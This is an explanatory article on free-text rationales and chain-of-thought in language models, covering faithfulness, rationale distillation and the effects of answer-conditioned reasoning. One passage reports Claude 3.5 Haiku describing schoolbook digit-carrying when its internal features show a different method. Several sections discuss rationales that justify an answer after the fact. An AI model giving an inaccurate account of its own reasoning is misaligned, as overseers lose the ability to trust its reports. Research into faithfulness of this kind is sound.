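# Free-text rationales for knowledge transfer and faithful reasoning in language models

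## What a free-text rationale is and what it is used for

A free-text rationale is an explanation, in ordinary language, of why an answer follows from a question. Both people and language models write rationales. Researchers train small models on rationales from large ones, hoping to transfer some of the large models' skill. They also read a model's rationales to find out why it answered as it did.

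A frequently used example comes from *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun" (the right answer), "tasty" and "indigestion". A crowd worker wrote the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

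That sentence supplies social knowledge that the question leaves out. An extractive rationale cannot do this because it only marks words of the input. Someone could mark "hamburger" and "friends", but the reader would still have to work out what friends have to do with fun. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, say that the marked words for this question leave out at least one step of reasoning. Marking works well when the reason is already in the text, as in a film review that complains about terrible acting. It fails on a sentence discussed by Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, in which a city government denies protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. To see that "they" means the government, one has to know how governments regard protests, which the sentence doesn't explain.

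Free text has a drawback, though. When an explanation marks words in the input, a researcher can delete those words and check whether the model's answer changes. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that this simple check is not available for a free-text rationale, because the rationale is not part of the input.

### From hand-written explanations to chains of thought

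*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) was one of the early large collections of human-written rationales. It built on an existing set of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers received each pair with the right label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and wrote an explanation using those words. A year later, Rajani and colleagues followed with CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), the source of the hamburger question, though many of its rationales are poor. In both projects the writers knew the right answer beforehand, so their rationales explain why that answer is right and do not describe any model's reasoning.

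In 2020 Narang and colleagues showed that a model could learn to explain its answers without any special components. They put the word "explain" in front of the input to T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, and trained the model to write an explanation after its answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting removed the need for training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples into the prompt, and large models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering. A chain of thought is a rationale that comes before the answer. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. But it only helped models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical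 chains and did worse than without them. Although small models could not produce good rationales when prompted, they might still learn from the rationales of large ones.

### Five ways to arrange question, rationale and answer

Researchers write I for the input (here the question and its choices), R for the rationale and O for the output (the answer), and the order of the letters matters.

| Arrangement | What happens | Can the rationale affect the answer? |
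|---|---|---|
| I→O | The model answers and explains nothing | There is no rationale |
| I→OR | The model answers, then writes a rationale | No |
| I→RO | The model writes a rationale, then answers | Yes, but the model can bypass it |
| I→R→O | One model writes a rationale, and another answers from it without the question | Yes, and the question has no other way through |
| IR→O | The model receives the question and a ready-made rationale, then answers | Yes, but the model can ignore it |

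The reason lies in how these models write. Each word depends on the words before it, so, as Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, put it, whichever of answer and rationale comes later is conditioned on the earlier one. In symbols, where p(A | B) is the probability of A given B:

I→OR: p(O | I) × p(R | I, O)

I→RO: p(R | I) × p(O | I, R)

In the I→OR line, R plays no part in the probability of O. Suppose the model has written "have fun" and goes on to explain. One could replace the explanation with nonsense and the answer would stand. (Training is a separate matter, since learning to write explanations changes the model's parameters and could change its answers to later questions. In the e-SNLI experiments it hardly did: accuracy was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without.)

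When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning to after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning at all, so the benefit of a chain of thought depends on its coming first. Even a chain that comes first may not affect the answer. The model still has the hamburger question in its input when it answers, so it may go straight from "friends" to "fun" and give the same answer whatever the sentence in between. A route like this, which bypasses the stated rationale, is a shortcut.

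The I→R→O pipeline closes that route by withholding the question from the answering model, which gets only the rationale and, for multiple choice, the list of options. But a rationale often makes little sense without its question. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park", but also why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". Wiegreffe and colleagues tested human-written rationales on CoS-E and found that a model given the rationale and the options got 84.8% right, while a model also given the question got 90.4%. Pipelines that generate their own rationales tend to do even worse.

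There is also a subtler problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model has to settle on an answer, at least implicitly, before it can write a rationale for one. If so, the shortcut has only moved upstream. The final answer really does depend on the rationale, but the rationale may defend a choice that the writing model made on grounds it never mentions. (Some pipelines, including the one that Rajani and colleagues built, also pass the question to the answering model, which reopens the original shortcut as well.)

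In IR→O, someone else supplies the rationale, which can greatly improve accuracy. Rajani and colleagues' model answered 63.8% of questions correctly without rationales and 89.8% with human-written rationales in both training and testing. They call the comparison unfair because the people who wrote the rationales had seen the answers. The result is an upper limit on how much rationales could help, and nobody has rationales like these for a question whose answer is unknown.

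### How a model learns from a rationale

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the training text, and the next-token loss adds up the penalties:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | input and all earlier tokens)

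If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 where that word appears in the hamburger rationale, the penalty is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty. Fine-tuning applies this process to a model already trained on a vast amount of general text, using a smaller set of examples for the task.

For an I→OR model, the training text would be "have fun" followed by the sentence about a good time. The loss falls as either the answer or the sentence becomes more likely, and no term in it measures whether the two are related. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large model could learn both tasks well without using shared information for them. Narang and colleagues concede that their own system might just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

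Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. In the simplest version, the teacher writes rationales and answers for thousands of questions, and the student is fine-tuned on that text with the ordinary next-token loss. The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. If the teacher wrote "fun", for example, its probabilities also show that "enjoyment" would have been nearly as good a word and "gravel" would not. Or the student can match the teacher's hidden states, the vectors that a network computes for each token before its output. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores each token.

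*KNIFE* (Chan, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) also uses teachers and students of equal size. The teacher has an advantage because it receives the rationale along with the question, while the student receives only the question. The student learns to imitate the hidden states that the teacher computes from the question and rationale.

### Correct, plausible, informative, faithful

People praise rationales for at least four different properties, which are easy to confuse. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical model that always picks the first option on a list. It answers "have fun" because that option comes first. Here are four rationales it might give.

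"Hamburgers usually contain beef." This is factually correct. It convinces nobody, has no bearing on the answer, and played no part in producing it.

A T5 model used by Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote a rationale close to "Having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do." This rationale is plausible, meaning that it would convince a reader, or at least one who reads it quickly. Taken literally, it is false, because the people are also trying to eat. Read less literally, it only repeats the answer.

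*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how informative a rationale is, meaning how far it offers a reason for the answer that the question did not contain. It compares the rationale with a "vacuous" one that merely joins question and answer into a statement, such as "People eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun". The rationale "Hamburgers contain a mild euphoric, which friends take together" is false and hard to believe, but it is informative because it gives a new reason for the same answer. Even a rationale for a wrong answer can score well if it adds new support for that answer.

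The rationale "'Have fun' is right because it comes first" gives no good reason for the answer, and it adds no information because the question already shows the order of the options. It is still faithful, because it reflects what actually produced the model's answer.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to define. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing them can change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor. The account must be complete, meaning that it names every critical cause, though not necessarily every internal computation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. Barez and colleagues say this last requirement is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call all four jointly necessary.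 The looser reading of soundness is better, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still accurate.

In one real case, a correct and plausible account was unfaithful. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku got the sum partly from something like a lookup table of rough results for adding numbers near 36 to numbers near 60. Researchers found this by tracing the model's internal features. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column, as taught in school.

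In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that human ratings should not be used to measure a rationale's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate the rationale would not need it. They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs. The worst case they describe is a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

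### Two jobs for one text

A rationale used to teach a smaller model succeeds if that model then answers new questions better, while one used to explain a model's answer must be faithful to how the model reached it. Many researchers rely on such explanations without checking that they are faithful. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation.

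A rationale that helps train a student model isn't necessarily useful as an explanation. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small models on questions with correct final answers. In one condition, the reasoning was deliberately wrong and pointed to the wrong facts, but this did not reliably lower the models' accuracy. When the models learned from correct reasoning instead, correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28% of test problems.

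In a further experiment, the most accurate student models were those trained on the long, rambling reasoning chains of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Yet in a survey of 100 people, R1's chains were rated the least interpretable of the four types. They still scored 3.39 out of 5, so they were not unreadable. The survey also asked about faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, participants could only judge how faithful the chains seemed.

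The gap between a rationale's usefulness for teaching and its faithfulness follows from the training set-up. A teacher's rationale is, at best, faithful to the teacher. The student learns to produce the same words, but the loss does not constrain what computation it uses to reach the answer. A student could reproduce the hamburger rationale exactly and still be picking the first option on the list. A faithful rationale can also be bad for teaching. "'Have fun' is right because it comes first" was faithful, but a student that learned this rule would get most multiple-choice questions wrong.

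## How training rationales are produced, with and without sight of the answer

The rationales used to train a student model may be written by a person, by a model that had to find the answer, or by a model that was given the answer in its prompt. In some systems, a program computes the answer and the record of its run supplies the steps. Most researchers then check only whether the rationale ends in the right answer, which leaves many flaws undetected.

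### Rationales from people

Paying people to write explanations is slow and expensive, and the results are uneven. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked 20 crowd workers to rank rationales for commonsense questions. Some came from a 6-billion-parameter model that had learned to explain its answers, and others were ones that Rajani and colleagues had collected from people. The crowd workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's rationales. Zelikman and colleagues take this as evidence that good explanations are hard to get from crowd workers, not that their model explains things as well as people can.

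A student model trained on human-written rationales can also make little use of the rationales it writes. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a T5 model on human rationales to write a rationale and then an answer. They then randomly replaced half the tokens in its rationales. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, fell by only about one point, so the answers hardly depended on the rationales. This student was slightly more accurate than those trained on machine-written rationales. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the human rationales fitted their answers poorly, which let the student treat explaining and answering as separate tasks and answer by shortcut.

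### Sampling without the answer

The usual alternative is rejection sampling, in which a model attempts each question without seeing the answer, often many times, and only the chains of thought that end correctly are kept. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the teacher and student are the same model, GPT-J. Zelikman and colleagues gave it ten worked examples, had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question, discarded the rationales with wrong answers and fine-tuned it on the rest. The improved model then wrote a new set, and they repeated the cycle until progress stopped. On CommonsenseQA this reached 68.8%, against 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone.

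Filtering rationales by whether they reach the correct answer works best when a model is unlikely to guess that answer. In column-by-column addition, a wrong step almost always makes the sum wrong, but on a five-choice question, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model works out 40% of the five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. Its guesses add another 12% of correct answers, so nearly a quarter of the rationales that pass the filter (12 out of 52) would accompany lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, the share would be 43%.

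Zelikman and colleagues found many such rationales among GPT-J's correct answers. A typical one consists of three claims: the answer must have some property, the chosen option has it, and the option is therefore right. It gives no reason for the second claim. Sampling more randomly made things worse because it produced more right answers with bad reasoning.

Rejection sampling also yields no rationales for questions the teacher never answers correctly. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, sampled 64 chains per problem from Qwen3-32B on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam. For about 13% of the hard problems, none of the chains was correct. A student trained on the correct chains would see many problems that its teacher finds easy but none of these.

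### Rationales from programs

Generating a rationale from a program can tie its steps more closely to the answer. *Fact* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for questions about images. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a Python program for each question without seeing the answer. The program might call vision tools to find certain objects and then count them. Gao and colleagues run the program, keep it only if its output matches the expected answer, and produce the rationale from the record of that run.

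Such a record is hard to read, so they delete branches that never ran and collapse the repeated steps of a loop into its final value. A small model trained to tell ordinary passages from the same passages with their sentences shuffled then checks for gaps in the logic, and a language model fills them in. Finally, they test each rationale on other vision models. A rationale gains a point if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and loses a point if the answer stays wrong. They discard rationales with a negative score.

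On GQA, a set of questions about how objects in a picture relate to each other, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 30.9% after training on answers alone. Adding rationales from programs with correct output gave 30.8%, so a verified chain of steps did not help by itself on this task. Editing the rationales raised the score to 31.9%, and the tryout on other models raised it to 32.4%. The gain was larger on simple counting questions, from 65.9% with answers alone to 70.1% with the whole procedure. Of the three kinds of editing, deleting unused branches helped most.

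The record is faithful to the program, which can't be said of most rationales. But the sentences that the language model added to fill the gaps don't correspond to anything the program ran. A rationale that simply states the answer would also pass the tryout, because it would turn wrong answers into right ones. The method also needs questions that a program can solve, and it is hard to imagine a program that could solve the hamburger question.

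### Showing the model the answer

When a model fails a question without seeing the answer, one can give it the answer and ask it to explain. STaR does this only for failed questions, in a second step that Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt lists five options with "(CORRECT)" beside "grocery cart", and the model writes a rationale for that choice. They remove this hint before training, so the model learns from the rationale as if it had written it without help.

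The hint step raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. On the math problems of GSM8K, it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, after ten additional rounds of training. The hinted rationales covered just 0.5% of the GSM8K training set, compared with 8.5% for CommonsenseQA.

In theory a hint should be harmless. With I for the question, R for the rationale and O for the correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

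p(R | I, O) = p(R | I) × p(O | I, R) / p(O | I)

The right-hand side describes sampling a rationale from p(R | I), without seeing the answer, and keeping it if it leads to O. Putting the answer in the prompt would be a quicker way to get the same rationales only if the model then wrote them with the probabilities on the left-hand side, and a language model does not apply Bayes' rule just because its prompt contains the answer. An explanation of why 36 is correct is a different kind of text from a solution to the problem, and the model's training data contain plenty of both.

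According to *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026), a full worked solution in the prompt helps a teacher model reach the right answer, but the teacher's own derivation may still lack steps. This problem also matters in on-policy self-distillation, where teacher and student are the same model and the teacher's only advantage is extra information in its prompt, such as the solution. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), such a teacher introduced shortcuts more often than it corrected errors.

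Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, found that putting the correct answer in the teacher's prompt barely helped a small student, whose accuracy on science questions rose from 29.3% to 30.3%. They warn about teachers that justify an answer instead of deriving it, but their measurements suggest that this teacher had little to correct, since its ten most likely next tokens on the student's own text overlapped with the student's by at least 85%.

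### Contrastive decoding

A model that is given the answer can still write a rationale that does not support it. Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 42% added nothing to what the question already said and 37% did not justify the answer. (Amazon Science's summary for general readers, *Teaching language models to reason consistently*, calls these faults "vacuous" and "irrelevant".) The teacher model that Wang and colleagues used, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, made similar mistakes when given the answer. Asked to explain why the writer Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, it wrote that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva is a Hindu god, and that Harris therefore does not worship Shiva.

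That rationale came from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Many tokens are probable whatever the answer is, because they follow naturally from the topic or from the words just before. Contrastive decoding marks these tokens down. The teacher computes its probabilities twice for the same unfinished rationale, once with the right answer a* in the prompt and once with a substitute a′. The next token t is the one with the highest score:

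score(t) = log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)]

Both probabilities also depend on the question, the examples in the prompt and the rationale so far. The first term favors fluent text, and the second favors tokens that the right answer makes more likely.

One of Wang and colleagues' questions is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the right answer is no. Suppose the teacher has written "Picking strawberries involves a lot of" and is choosing between two words. The numbers here are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

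| Next word | Probability with "no" | Probability with "yes" | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.20 | 0.19 | −1.61 | 0.05 | −1.56 |
| bending | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | 1.61 | −0.69 |

Greedy decoding would choose "fruit", which is twice as probable, but contrastive decoding chooses "bending", which relates to a bad back. However, the formula sets no minimum for a word's probability given the right answer. A word with probability 0.01 given the right answer and 0.0001 given the wrong one would score 0 and beat both, even if it looked strange in the sentence.

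The substitute can be an empty string or a wrong answer. An empty string marks down words that are likely when no answer is given. A wrong answer goes further, by favoring words that separate the right answer from a rival. Three annotators judged 100 rationales for StrategyQA, the set of yes/no questions that includes the one about strawberries. These are the shares that passed each test:

| Decoding | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
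|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive, empty answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The improvement is sizable and grammar suffers little, but more than a third of the best rationales still fail to support their answers. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their approval doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In one rationale that they rated above its greedy counterpart, the reason given for a dozen pickles being bad for high blood pressure is that they contain 0.5 grams of sodium and the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams, even though 0.5 grams is only about a fifth of that intake.

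Contrastive decoding needs a second pass through the teacher for every token. It also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which is why Wang and colleagues used an open model. They also swapped the right and wrong answers to produce rationales for wrong answers, and trained a student to follow each of these to its wrong answer, so that its answers would depend on its rationales.

### What the hint costs the student

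In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of answer-conditioning. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, write chains of thought for the same math problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They discarded every chain with a wrong final answer and kept the 935 problems that had a correct chain under both prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of chains, with identical settings.

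| Test | Student trained on answer-blind chains | Student trained on answer-conditioned chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university science and math) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

These scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the blind chains left its score essentially unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned chains lowered it substantially. The loss grew with difficulty, from none on the easiest level of MATH-500 to about 20 points on the two hardest. The two AIME exams have only 60 problems in total, but the gap between the blind and answer-conditioned chains was at least 26 points in every run.

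Length does not explain the result. The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each blind chain to the length of its counterpart. A student trained on the shortened chains scored 95.0.

The blind and answer-conditioned chains differ in where the answer appears. Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate as the share of chains that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% for the blind chains and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The two prompts therefore produced different kinds of text even after the same filter, which the argument from Bayes' rule leaves out. The student trained on answer-conditioned chains also tended to state its answer early. On test problems, where it could not see the answer, 48.7% of its chains stated their final answer early, against 36.5% for the student trained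 on blind chains. It also reached no answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, against 0.4% for the other student.

To test whether stating the answer early caused the harm, Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned chains into 438 that gave the answer early and 497 that gave it late or never, and trained a student on each group. Because the two groups might contain different kinds of problems, they also trained students on chains written for the same problems without sight of the answer. In one training run, the student trained on the early chains scored 29.8 points lower than its counterpart, and the student trained on the late chains scored 8.6 points lower.

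The difference between those penalties is 21.2 points in the first run, but the paper's main figure is 16.9, an average over three runs. The students trained on early and late chains were 22.0 points apart in the first run, 13.2 and 18.0 in the other two. Subtracting the same 0.8-point gap between the blind students from all three gives an average of 16.9, which suggests that Lee and colleagues trained the blind students only once. Early chains carry a much larger penalty than late ones on either figure, but late chains carry one too.

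In a more direct experiment, Lee and colleagues took each early chain and removed only the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8, recovering most of the loss.

The penalty varies a good deal between models. Lee and colleagues trained eight models on chains that each model had produced itself. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 29.8 points, while a Llama-based one lost 1.2. The loss was larger where the hint had raised the answer-first rate more. When they instead trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Qwen3-8B's chains, which is closer to ordinary distillation, the penalty averaged 6.9 points. The three runs gave 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so the penalty for small students is much less certain. Code was also affected, with an average penalty of 9.5 points on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks.

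### Seeing the answer or arguing for it

The answer-conditioned prompt reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Lee and colleagues separated these two effects by changing the instruction while keeping the answer visible. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end, the student scored 90.7 on MATH-500, recovering 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points (about 73%, although their text says "two-thirds"). With two more neutral instructions, the scores were 93.7 and 94.3, close to the blind student's 95.1. The gap may be slightly wider, because those students trained under a slightly different set-up in which a single blind run scored 96.2. Still, most of the harm comes from asking the model to argue toward the answer.

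Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, reached a less encouraging result with a similar instruction. They measured how strongly a visible answer steers the writing of a rationale, using entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and low when one stands out:

steering = average over tokens of [entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer]

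Peng and colleagues rescaled this measure so that a chain written without sight of the answer marks the low end and a copy of the answer marks the high end. Ordinary answer-conditioned rationales scored 47.5. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised the steering score to 52.5. They compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to, but they did not look inside the model for any such process.

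Differences in instructions and material help reconcile the two findings. Lee and colleagues told the model to work the problem out, while Peng and colleagues told it to hide something. Lee and colleagues used math problems with short answers, whereas Peng and colleagues used chat requests with long reference responses. Peng and colleagues had more success when the model first outlined abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled them in. The steering score dropped to 33.3 and the students improved.

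In their most dramatic result, Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 after training on ordinary answer-conditioned rationales. But the training set contained little comparable math, and no student model trained on rationales written without sight of the answer was tested on AIME 2025, so it is unclear how much of the drop was caused by the visible answer. In a smaller comparison on open-ended chat requests, ordinary forward reasoning scored 45.2 and answer-conditioned reasoning scored 44.0.

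### When a hint may still be worth it

Lee and colleagues' main experiment leaves out the questions for which STaR uses hints. The model could solve all 935 problems without seeing the answer, so hints did not add any problems to the training set. In a separate test they imitated STaR by taking rationales written without the answer and adding hinted rationales for problems the model had failed. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2 on MATH-500 with the additions and 95.2 without them. A weaker model with more left to learn lost only 1.5 points, but in both cases the benefit of the additional problems did not make up for the harm done by the hinted rationales.

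In HEAL they did pay. Zhang and colleagues start with a failed chain, find the point in its first third where the teacher's uncertainty jumps most, and go back one step. The teacher then continues from its own text with the answer as a hint. To catch fake derivations, they calculate a ratio for each step:

suspicion = how surprising the step is / how uncertain the answer remains after it

A step such as "Since the reference answer is 36, the final answer is 36" is abrupt and leaves no doubt about the answer, so its ratio is high. Zhang and colleagues drop the 20% of chains with the highest peak ratios. The student first trains on chains written without sight of the answer, then also on hinted and repaired chains in later stages.

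Across five tests, a student based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained with HEAL averaged 58.9%, compared with 49.3% for standard rejection sampling and 51.1% for rejection sampling with as many attempts as HEAL used. On AIME 2024 the student scored 54.0%, but only 42.1% without the suspicion filter. Even the unfiltered score beat the 34.2% from rejection sampling with the larger budget, which suggests that hinted chains are not always a net loss. This student began at 19.2%, whereas Qwen3-8B already scored near the maximum on Lee and colleagues' main test. New hard problems help a model more when it cannot yet solve them. However, the exam has just 30 problems, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is a rule of thumb that can let invalid reasoning through.

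Multiple-choice questions may be another exception. Lee and colleagues tested their two main students on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2 against 37.6 for the blind one. On MMLU, which covers general academic knowledge, the scores were 54.0 and 54.8. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues argue that choosing an option takes little derivation, so a habit of skipping derivations does no harm. But both students had trained on math chains, so the result is not direct evidence about a student that learns from answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions.

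SCOTT trains that kind of student, since all four of its datasets are multiple-choice, yes/no or true/false. There are reasons to expect hints to do less harm on such questions. A rationale about strawberries and back pain supplies only a fact or two, so the hint has no long search to cut short. Blind sampling is also a weaker alternative, because half of all guesses on a yes/no question pass the filter. Contrastive decoding cannot work without the answer, because it would have nothing to contrast. STaR gained more from hints on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K, which is consistent with less harm on commonsense questions, although far more hinted rationales went into the CommonsenseQA training set. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues trained matched students on blind and answer-conditioned rationales for the same commonsense questions, which would settle the matter.

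## Training a small model to write a large model's rationales

The most direct way to pass on a teacher's rationales is to train the student to write them. This method, called sequence-level distillation, uses the teacher's texts but not its probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach. This is partly because companies often don't release their models' probabilities, and partly because models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond directly.

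### The standard procedure

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, set out three steps:

1. Prompt the teacher with a question followed by "Let's think step by step". The teacher writes a rationale and then an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer is right. Turn it into a training pair, with the question as input and the rationale plus answer as the text to produce.
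3. Fine-tune the student on these pairs with the ordinary next-token loss.

For questions about dates, 27.6% of the teacher's correct answers came with faulty reasoning but still passed the filter. Ho and colleagues' tests suggested that such rationales could still help the student, so a stricter filter, which would leave fewer training examples, is not always better.

With I for the question, R for the rationale and O for the answer, the loss splits into two sums, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-based Progressive Chain-of-Thought Distillation for LLMs*, write it:

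loss = −Σ log p(next rationale token | I, rationale so far) − Σ log p(next answer token | I, R, answer so far)

The first sum trains the student to write the teacher's rationale from the question, and the second trains it to give the answer from the question and the rationale. Every token has the same weight, so a filler word such as "simply" counts as much as a token in the calculation beside it. The rationale usually dominates the total because it may run to thousands of tokens, while the answer has one or two. Since the second sum also includes the question, the student can still learn to answer from the question without using the rationale.

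### Learning the answer and the rationale as separate tasks

A student that writes a rationale for every question is slow and expensive to run. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this by splitting the training into two tasks. They put a prefix in front of each question to mark whether the student should produce the answer (the "label") or the rationale, so the trained student could answer without writing a rationale.

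One of their examples concerns Jesse, whose room measures 11 feet by 15 and who already has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need to cover the floor? The two methods would train on roughly these texts:

| Method | Input | Text the student learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Question | The area is length times width, so the floor is 11 × 15 square feet. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16. |
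| Separate tasks | "Label" + question | (11 × 15) − 16 |
| Separate tasks | "Rationale" + question | The area is length times width, so the floor is 11 × 15 square feet. |

The loss for the separate tasks is

loss = −log p(O | I, "label") − λ log p(R | I, "rationale")

where λ sets how much the rationale task counts. Neither term contains both R and O, so the student never practices getting from one to the other. Learning to write rationales can improve its answers only by changing the parameters that the two tasks share. In use, the student answers directly. One could also ask it for a rationale, but that rationale would have played no part in the answer and might even contradict it.

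Hsieh and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher and a T5 model with 220 million parameters as the student. On all four test sets, the student did better when it learned to produce rationales and answers as separate tasks than when it learned to write a rationale and then an answer. The margin was widest on ANLI, a deliberately difficult set of sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, where the student scored 49.6% with separate tasks, 43.5% with a rationale followed by an answer, and 43.6% after training on answers alone. On the other three sets, separate tasks beat training on answers alone by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

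Distilling Step-by-Step may help less when the student starts out stronger. *Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended the loss to several teachers, with one rationale task for each, and used students already trained to follow instructions. For an 80-million-parameter student, its method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.7% and Distilling Step-by-Step by 10.0%, in relative terms. For a 780-million-parameter student, the margins were 5.1% and 11.8%, which implies that Distilling Step-by-Step left that student about 6% worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

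### The first experiments

In 2022 Ho and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on rationales written by the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest of the small models scored 5.0% when only prompted to think step by step, 15.0% after training on answers alone and 33.3% after training on rationales. On questions about who ends up with which object after a series of swaps, the same model trained on rationales scored 64.4%, compared with 50.2% for the 175-billion-parameter model.

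However, the same student did better when trained on answers alone on five of the 12 datasets. The biggest gap was on CommonsenseQA, where the student scored 76.2% with answers alone and 56.8% with rationales. The teacher scored only 61.8% there, so a student that copied it well was unlikely to match one that learned directly from the correct answers.

Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on PaLM's rationales and raised its score on GSM8K from 8.1% to 22.0%. Much of the remaining error was bad arithmetic, since correcting each equation with a calculator raised the score to 38.2%. Showing PaLM the right answer before it wrote each rationale raised its accuracy on these problems from 60.0% to 79.4%, which left more rationales to train on. They did not test whether student models learned less from these rationales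 than from rationales PaLM wrote without seeing the answer.

The paper's text also reports a gain on StrategyQA, from 68.1% to 72.0%, but its results table shows that the student scoring 72.0% was trained on the reasoning steps supplied with the dataset. Students trained on rationales from PaLM and GPT-3 scored 67.2% and 63.8%, both worse than training on answers alone.

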